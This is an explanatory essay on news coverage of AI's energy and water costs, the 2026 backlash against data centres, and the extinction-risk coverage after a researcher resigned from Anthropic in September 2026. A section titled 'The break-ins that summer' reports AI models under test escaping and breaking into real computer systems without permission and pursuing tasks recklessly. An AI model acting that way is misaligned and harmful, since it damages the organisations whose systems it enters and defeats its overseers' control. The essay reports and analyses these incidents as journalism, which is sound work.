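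Before 2025, reporters often had to tie stories about AI's energy and water use to other news. In December 2020, The Conversation explained why AI uses so much power in an article that opened with Google forcing out an ethics researcher, evidently Timnit Gebru, whose paper had discussed the carbon footprint of language models. The article also repeated the comparison to five cars. Companies' annual reports gave reporters another occasion, and Fortune used them to write that water consumption had risen 34% at Microsoft and 20% at Google between 2021 and 2022.

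Good figures for ChatGPT's energy use were scarce, so a poor estimate lasted for years. In 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. A researcher applied that ratio to Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search and got about 3 watt-hours per exchange. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, and the search figure was 14 years old, but the result became the standard estimate for ChatGPT.

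Luccioni and colleagues read 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy consumption that Google News listed in April 2025. The 3 watt-hour figure or the tenfold comparison appeared in 53% of them, and 75% gave some estimate for a query without mentioning its uncertainty or source. Only 5% called for caution. No one has shown an error rate nearly this high for extinction stories, but nobody seems to have checked them in the same way.

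News outlets also cited a favourable estimate as evidence that AI would help to stop climate change. Boston Consulting Group claimed in 2021 that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10%, and repeated the claim in a 2023 report that Google commissioned. Luccioni and colleagues found no calculation behind it, only the firm's experience with its clients.

### A tiny prompt and a large total

In August 2025 Google published measurements from its own data centres. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to Gemini, Google's chatbot, used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. They compared the electricity to watching television for nine seconds and the water to five drops. Journalists can very easily report a company statement that gives exact figures and familiar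 comparisons.

Suppose people send a billion such prompts a day:

| | One prompt | One day | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.24 watt-hours | 240 megawatt-hours | 88,000 megawatt-hours |
| Water | 0.26 millilitres | 260,000 litres | 95 million litres |

In less than six days, those prompts would use as much electricity as training GPT-3 did. The real total would probably be higher, because a few text prompts use far more than the median. Google's figure also leaves out training, users' own devices and the networks that carry the prompts.

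The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (485 trillion watt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. It would take about 5.5 trillion prompts a day, at 0.24 watt-hours each, to use that much, or nearly 700 for every person alive. Short chatbot answers must therefore account for a small part of the total. The rest includes training, video generation, software agents and ordinary computing such as streaming and email. In November 2026 the agency projected that data centres' consumption would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, and that AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase.

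A reader can reasonably worry about the power grid without feeling guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, but a 33-fold increase in the number of prompts would have cancelled out the saving.

The companies' figures are hard to compare, despite their precision. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours and about 0.3 millilitres of water, but he did not explain what he had counted. Mistral, a French AI company, reported 45 millilitres for a typical answer, about 170 times Google's figure. That ratio doesn't show how much more water Mistral's chatbot uses, because Google counted the water that cools its data centres, whereas Mistral used a life-cycle assessment, which usually covers much more. Google's electricity figure also depends on the method, and would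 have been 0.10 watt-hours under the narrower one common in earlier studies, which mainly covers the active AI chips.

People who live near a data centre need to know how much water that site uses. The Google site that consumed the most, in Iowa, went through about 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024, according to WIRED. That is enough water for 39 billion median Gemini prompts. Whether it is too much depends on the local supply, which can't be judged from the five drops per prompt or the global total.

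### The wrong units in Chile

The best-documented error about AI's water use is in *Empire of AI*, a 2025 bestseller by Karen Hao, who also wrote MIT Technology Review's "five cars" article. Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population.

Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, D.C., questioned the figure on his blog. Hao (2025) then investigated with a Chilean collaborator and published a correction. A Chilean government document had labelled the residents' water use in litres when the numbers were in cubic metres, which are 1,000 times larger. According to Google's environmental report, the data centre could use 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year. The residents had used 5.10 billion litres in 2019. The data centre could therefore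 use 1.045 times as much water as the residents, not more than 1,000 times as much.

Cerrillos has about 88,000 residents, so the document implied that each of them used 0.16 litres of water a day, less than a glass, for drinking, cooking and washing. Hao took full responsibility for the mistake and acknowledged that this quick calculation would have caught it.

Masley thought even the corrected ratio was too high. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, he put the data centre's likely use at 0.22 times the city's. Hao said she used the maximum that Google was allowed to draw because researchers disagree on how much to discount such a figure, and because companies sometimes ask for more water after they have built. Amazon, for example, asked a regional government in Spain for 48% more water at three existing sites. Hao's statement that the data centre "could use" more water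 than the residents is defensible, but a reader might mistake the legal limit for a forecast.

Hao also corrected a sentence saying that AI could "consume" more than a trillion gallons of water worldwide in 2027. The researchers had estimated withdrawals, which news stories often treat as the same as consumption. A power station may withdraw water from a river and return most of it, whereas water that evaporates in a cooling tower is consumed.

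Industry groups have used such mistakes. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, which approvingly shared one of Masley's posts, called data centres' water use "minimal". Masley denies that industry pays him. WIRED's experts took a middle position. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, saw no nationwide crisis in the near term but expected serious trouble in places already short of water. Chile was approaching its 15th straight year of drought, and Google halted the Cerrillos project after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer. The story was still worth reporting with the correct ratio, which was a thousand times smaller.

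### Council meetings, governors and a ballot

By 2026, companies were building so many data centres that reporters could now tie stories about their energy and water use to specific events, as angry people turned up at council votes, protests and utility hearings. Pew Research Center counted more than 1,500 new American data centres at some stage of development in February 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* that opponents had formed 833 groups in 49 states.

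The figures in that headline come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), a report by a research group that tracks local opposition and sells its detailed findings. The group counted projects that opponents had blocked "or delayed", but the headline leaves out the last two words. The omission matters because waiting six months for a permit is very different from abandoning a project. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the group's figures for the second quarter. For the third quarter, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports outright cancellations, as counted by another firm, Relae.

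| Quarter of 2026 | Counted by | What it counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Second | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

The table doesn't show that opposition faded through the year, because Relae used a much narrower definition. Its total was also more than double the seven cancellations of a year earlier. The numbers don't show that the industry is retreating either, since even the 75 projects would be only about 5% of Pew's list if the two lists matched.

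State politicians responded quickly, filing more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, imposed the first statewide moratorium on new "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, ordered an audit and a pause in new connections to the grid. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, also names Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, and notes that he and Abbott had both welcomed the industry earlier. Lichtenberg writes mainly about a researcher's resignation from Anthropic that September, and suggests that anger about data centres helped the researcher's warning spread.

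Public opinion moved in the same direction, although the polls asked different questions:

| Poll | Result |
|---|---|
| Politico, October 2026 | 50% oppose a data centre within three miles of home, up from 28% in January |
| Rasmussen Reports, November 2026 | 57% would oppose construction in their area |
| Gallup and Economist/YouGov, cited in September 2026 | At least 71% oppose a local data centre |
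| Reuters/Ipsos, cited in September 2026 | 64% say rapid building is not a good thing |

The first row, from Politico's *Poll* (2026), is the most useful because it tracks one series over time. The gap between 50% and 71% may come from the wording or from how each pollster treated people with no opinion. The figure in Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* falls between them. The last two rows come from Lichtenberg. Opposition rose among voters of all parties between January and July, according to Parks's *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum* (2026).

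On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres, and the side that favoured restrictions won 46. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted about 260,000 votes, 73% of them for that side. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning of 546 acres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. The side that favoured restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where the measure required an independent review of large industrial projects and did not mention data centres.

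These results are lopsided, but they don't represent the whole country because they come from places where somebody cared enough to put the question on the ballot. According to *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen, 2026), 90% of public comments at local government meetings were negative, but these are also unrepresentative because contented neighbours seldom attend.

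It is less clear whether the issue decided any races for higher office. Rasmussen Reports described a huge impact on the midterm elections, but Data Center Watch had written in September that evidence that data centres consistently decided elections was limited.

### Bills, land or the climate?

Lundry argues that this was an election about affordability, and that data centres were the part of it voters could see. Good evidence supports this view. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% of people worried about higher electricity rates, and President Trump promised that technology companies would absorb the increases. Colman (2026) reports in *Data center industry confronts the affordability debate* that the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, launched a publicity campaign in May to show that data centres were not the chief cause of rising bills.

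But money doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports polling that suggests developers can't buy support. Berger's *Local news coverage shows Trump's pledge to electricity ratepayers* found that local reporting covered many complaints besides electricity costs. Independence County in Arkansas banned data centres until 2031 because of its limited water supply, before anyone had proposed one. Other local rules deal with noise and how far a building must be from its neighbours.

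Emissions are harder to find in these disputes, perhaps because the news coverage grew out of local politics, which probably favoured the harms that a local vote can prevent. A county can protect its water, its quiet and perhaps its electricity bills by sending a data centre somewhere else, but the emissions would do the same damage from the next county. A resident who voted for a ban might also have been thinking about the climate, though the ballot included no question about it.

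### Has the coverage caught up?

Coverage of data centres grew, and the best available figures come from INK, a public relations agency for technology and energy companies. Media mentions of data centres rose 115% in a year, and half of the coverage in leading outlets touched on energy and electricity, according to LaBuff in *Special Media Report* (2025). INK's *Media trends analysis* reports a further rise of 51% in the six months to mid-2026. If the second period directly followed the first and INK counted mentions the same way in both, mentions more than tripled (2.15 × 1.51 = 3.2).

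Much of that was business news. INK attributes part of the latest rise to Amazon's AI revenue and a $150 billion investment by Microsoft. AllSides' *The Wall Street Journal Has a Strong Pro-Data Center Bias* (2026) accuses the newspaper of publishing more about data centres and presenting them favourably. An article that celebrates a new site adds to INK's total even if it mentions no environmental harm. But INK thinks the emphasis has shifted from the potential size of the opportunity to problems such as grid capacity, water and community trust.

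No published count seems to compare this coverage with extinction coverage through 2026. In the 2022 to 2024 sample, articles mentioning existential risk outnumbered those mentioning environmental costs by almost four to one. Environmental coverage would have had to almost quadruple to catch up, even if extinction coverage had not grown, so a tripling of data-centre mentions, many of them about investment, would not have been enough. But INK probably missed some small newspapers' reports on council meetings, and the subject probably grew fastest in local outlets.

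Anyone doing a new count would also have to decide how to classify stories about electricity bills. A story about a family whose bill has doubled because of a data centre describes an effect of AI's demand for power, but a coder could reasonably file it under economic harm. If coders filed most of the new stories that way, the environmental share could stay close to 2% even in a year when voters rejected data centres in almost every town that held a vote on them.

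## The extinction coverage of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, eight weeks before the data-centre ballots, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from huge quantities of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

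Coxon's main worry was recursive self-improvement, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) defines as a hypothetical future AI's ability to improve its own capabilities automatically. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

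The posts exposed no specific wrongdoing. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the race would push it to cut corners later. He had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

### Colleagues and politicians

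Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend, replied that Coxon was "correct". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed the account. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to software blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

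They disagreed about the remedy. Coxon's thread raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving AI models. Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay published the day before his CNN interview, but said this did not mean halting training.

Lichtenberg reported that within about two days Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already working on a bill to pause AI development, arranged a briefing for senators. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" models. President Trump said he had no concerns about AI, according to Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026).

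### How newsrooms played it

Coxon made it easy for reporters to cover him. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his first post. Critics saw the timing as a sign of a coordinated campaign, but paddo thought it was an ordinary embargo, in which a reporter gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time.

PBS, the American public broadcaster, opened its main evening news programme with the resignation on 9 September. Coxon also spoke to WIRED, Bret Baier of Fox News and Ari Melber of MS NOW. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, a hostile article on a conservative site, lists Variety, Time and NBC News among the other outlets that ran the story. Even the Society of Environmental Journalists included a feature on extinction in its news digest, under the title *AI Could Possibly End Humanity. How Are Humans Supposed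 to Process That?* (2026).

Some journalists were uneasy about the coverage. The Fox News column described a "tidal wave" of stories set off by "a guy no one's ever heard of", and conceded that the journalists discussing the threat had little idea how serious it was. It argued that the volume of stories had by itself created a sense of crisis, though it did not accuse most of the media of sharing Coxon's view. *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026), in the Irish Times, complained that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

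Emily Forlini, Fortune's senior AI reporter, noticed that the story had spread beyond the technology pages when an arts reporter asked her in a group chat what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". She recounts this in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). The headline is a small example of how the warning changed as newsrooms repeated it. Coxon had described what people in the industry believed, but the headline presented this as his own claim.

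Figures also changed as they were repeated. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the presenter seemed to attribute Hubinger's 10% estimate to Coxon. The summary of paddo's post says Hubinger expected a greater than 10% chance "this decade", but Hubinger had written "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, but that figure counted views, and one person can account for several.

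None of these errors was as bad as the false report that a drone had killed someone, but dates and probabilities were almost the only checkable details in the warning. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, argues that reporters should keep the word "could", because without it a possible outcome becomes a deadline. A forecast that dangerous systems will exist by 2030 is also much weaker than a forecast that companies will release them, safeguards will fail and everyone will be dead by then.

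### Three resignations compared

Two earlier resignations provide a rough natural experiment. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, and both posted warnings on the same social network. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's.

| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Led safety research at OpenAI | Led Anthropic's safeguards research team | Pretraining researcher |
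| Key phrase | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | "The world is in peril" | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" |
| Reported views | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | Over 150 million in under 48 hours |
| Opposition to data centres | Barely tracked | Becoming a majority | Clear majority |
| Summer 2026 break-ins by AI models | Not yet | Not yet | Already in the news |

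By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's. After roughly two days, it had about 150 times as many views as Sharma's had at the same point. If fear of AI alone drove attention, and the three warnings were equally frightening, the earlier posts should have drawn far more views than they did.

But they were not equally frightening. Leike's best-known line is a complaint about a company's priorities. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* described Sharma's letter as cryptic and said it did not specify why he was leaving. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) objected that he never explained what the peril was. Coxon said plainly who might die and when. So the comparison doesn't rule out fear as an explanation for the gap, and clearer writing may account for part of it.

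The wording was probably not the only reason Coxon's post spread further than Sharma's, because people who saw Coxon's were less likely to repost it. Sharma's post got about 5,000 reposts from a million views, or one for every 200. Coxon's had 164,000 reposts by 13 September, or about one for every 1,000 views. Sharma's higher rate may only mean that more of his readers were already interested in AI safety, since a post usually reaches sympathetic followers before it reaches strangers.

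The comparison also weakens the explanation that extinction warnings get covered because the people giving them are famous. That explanation fitted 2023 well. Famous signatories helped to put the extinction statement in the news, and Geoffrey Hinton was already well known when he left Google. But Coxon was junior to both Leike and Sharma, and hardly anyone had heard of him.

### Support from inside the companies

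Coxon's warning may have gained its authority from the people who replied to it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger endorsed it. Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who had the exclusive, told PBS News Hour that Anthropic's staff could easily have distanced themselves from Coxon. Instead, one of its leading scientists agreed with him and gave a numerical estimate of the danger. Ramkumar also thought it mattered that Coxon was quitting the industry, which made it harder to accuse him of advertising its products.

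paddo goes further and attributes the reach to the replies rather than the message, borrowing the term "preference cascade" from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In a preference cascade, many people privately hold an opinion but keep quiet until someone else says it, and each person who speaks makes it safer for the next. This fits Coxon's remark that executives sound sensible in the press and "express fear privately".

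But in July 2026, Lichtenberg notes, more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders. The letter had far more support than Coxon got but much less effect, perhaps because its wording was cautious. It is also uncertain whether the replies caused the post's reach, because senior people are more likely to answer a post that is already spreading. Hourly view counts from before and after Hubinger's reply would help settle this, but none seem to be public.

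### Data centres and cascades

Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is that Coxon's warning reached Americans who had already turned against data centres. There was no such backlash when Hinton left Google, and Sharma resigned in the month that opinion began to turn.

This explains the politicians' interest better than it explains the view count. A senator whose constituents are angry about electricity bills has a reason to sound worried about AI companies. But opposition to local data centres roughly doubled in 2026, from about a third of people to 71% or more in some polls, while views rose about 150-fold. Nobody has shown that the people who shared the post also objected to data centres.

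Small changes in opinion can have large effects if people influence one another. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call one version of this an availability cascade. As Lichtenberg describes their idea, someone expresses a belief, other people repeat it, and it seems more plausible because it keeps coming up, so still more people repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as well as a false one, so 169 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right or wrong.

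A related idea, the information cascade, shows how little a crowd's agreement can mean. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be true or false, and each person's private hunch about it is right two times in three. The first two people announce that they believe it. A third person has a hunch that it is false, but is outnumbered two to one, so it makes sense to agree with them. Everyone who follows is in the same position, so a million endorsements contain no more information than the first two. If the warning is false, there is a one in nine chance (1/3 × 1/3) that the first two hunches are both wrong.

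Hubinger, Marks and Benton had their own experience of the systems, so they were not copying strangers in this way. But they worked for the same company and presumably talked to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who reached the same view separately.

Newsrooms can form their own cascade. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic told Straight Arrow that journalists feel as if the whole world is discussing something because people in their own social media feeds are, and he called the result a "swarming effect". An editor who saw Coxon's view count on 9 September had a reason to run the story, and each new story gave other editors another reason.

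A cascade probably best explains the size of the gap between the posts, since chance and imitation can produce a hundredfold difference between two similar warnings. It doesn't explain why this warning started a cascade. Coxon's clear wording, the support from Anthropic and the events of that summer are all plausible reasons, but three resignations are too few to show which of them mattered.

### The break-ins that summer

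OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that models they were testing had escaped and entered real computer systems without permission, Huamani reports. Both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards. OpenAI's case was the attack on Hugging Face, which Ramkumar said involved hundreds of AI agents working together. Anthropic went on to disclose four incidents. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had connected them to the internet by mistake, the company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in those four cases.

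These incidents let reporters covering extinction risk name an organisation whose systems a model had entered. In 2023 they had to rely on a colonel's thought experiment or a chatbot's love letter. Forlini wrote that the Hugging Face attack was "a tangible example of how AI can go rogue" and would be a crime if a person did it.

The incidents also make it harder to separate existing harms from existential risk. Breaking into a company's network is an existing harm, but people worried about losing control of AI have also long predicted this kind of behaviour. A coder who had to put an article about Hugging Face into one category could reasonably choose cybersecurity, system failure or existential risk, and that choice might change a count for 2026 considerably.

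The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that includes an entry for the resignation itself, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). The monitor collects both things that went wrong and things that might, so the entry may follow its rules. But a researcher who used the total number of entries to measure harm would be counting a warning about AI as damage done by AI.

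The break-ins don't make extinction much easier to forecast. Davila Montenegro argues that a major cyberattack, the collapse of institutions and human extinction are different outcomes, and that evidence for a major cyberattack can't establish the probability of extinction. One model ignored signs that its target was real, which shows that testers can lose control of a model for a while, but not that it could resist being switched off or kill anyone. And as Melanie Mitchell said of the OpenAI case, the company's own engineers had made the escape possible, so the same facts also support a story about careless management.

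### Was corporate power the missing story?

The technology journalist Karl Bode thought the press had overlooked careless and unaccountable management. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) wrote that the real story was "corporate power and corruption dismantling all public interest protections". He argued that extinction warnings let outlets chase clicks without challenging anyone rich or powerful, and that media owners were content with this. In his earlier article, he complained that words such as "corruption" and "deregulation" were absent from the coverage.

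He gave examples of neglected stories. Most technology companies had abandoned their climate goals during the AI boom, he wrote, and the Trump administration had dismissed people responsible for preparing the country for cyberattacks. He also cited a lawsuit claiming that insurers used AI with a 90% error rate to force elderly patients out of care. Coxon, meanwhile, told Fox News that he agreed with Trump that "global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed". Bode argues in *Selling You The End Of The World* that such harms get less coverage because most of AI's real problems would make a bad film.

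Some of his criticism is misdirected. Bode repeatedly says the press told people that software had become sentient, but Coxon's posts were about systems that could hack, gain resources and escape control, none of which requires sentience. Bode also gives no count of the missing words. Some prominent coverage did discuss the companies' interests, though it didn't go as far as Bode wanted. The PBS News Hour presenter raised the suspicion that executives sound alarms to shape regulation in their favour, and Axios noted that Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

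For journalists who thought the coverage justified, Hubinger's position was a better argument than the size of the threat. Stanciuc stressed that Hubinger was the person responsible for the work and was describing its state on the record. Axios drew a comparison with the head of safety at an aircraft maker saying there was a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of planes would end in catastrophe. Newspapers would report that without first proving that the planes would crash. On this view, Hubinger's reply was itself a story about corporate power, because a private company was building something that its own specialist thought might kill everyone.

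That is a strong reason to report the warning, but not to repeat it for two weeks without finding out more. Forlini still wanted to hear from credible insiders, and valued Coxon's decision to give up his Anthropic shares. But she wanted "receipts", meaning emails, named projects, or occasions when managers had ignored signs of danger. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he had revealed no non-public information about either company. Getting that information would take slow reporting like ProPublica's on COMPAS.

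Others questioned the premise. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who described a "tsunami of media attention", argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligence. On 18 September, WNYC's public radio programme On the Media devoted part of *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* to two competing narratives, one that maximises AI's power and one that minimises it. Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker discussed how both risk misunderstanding the technology.

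Some of the extinction stories also covered other harms. Axios ended its article with jobs, power bills and data centres, and Forlini mentioned "energy-sucking" data centres when she explained why the public was ready to listen. Both references were brief, and neither article mentioned discrimination.

### From October to December

The resignation led to further news pegs. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 20 October protesters stood outside its San Francisco headquarters with "Freeze AI Now" signs.

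News publishers had their own conflicts with AI companies. Jason Pramas's *The Entire Journalism Industry Is on a Collision Course With AI* (Portside, 2026) describes a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft by his organisation and 59 other publishers, with more than 500 outlets in total. The New York Times had been suing both companies for three years. These lawsuits complicate Bode's picture of media owners who protect the technology industry, since many of those owners were demanding money from it. Publishers also had more reason to chase clicks, because Google searches were sending them fewer visitors. Pramas cites a one-third fall across more than 2,500 sites between November 2024 and November 2025.

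Bode predicted in September that the panic would produce no regulation in the public interest. By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, including one to place government evaluators inside the companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by then.
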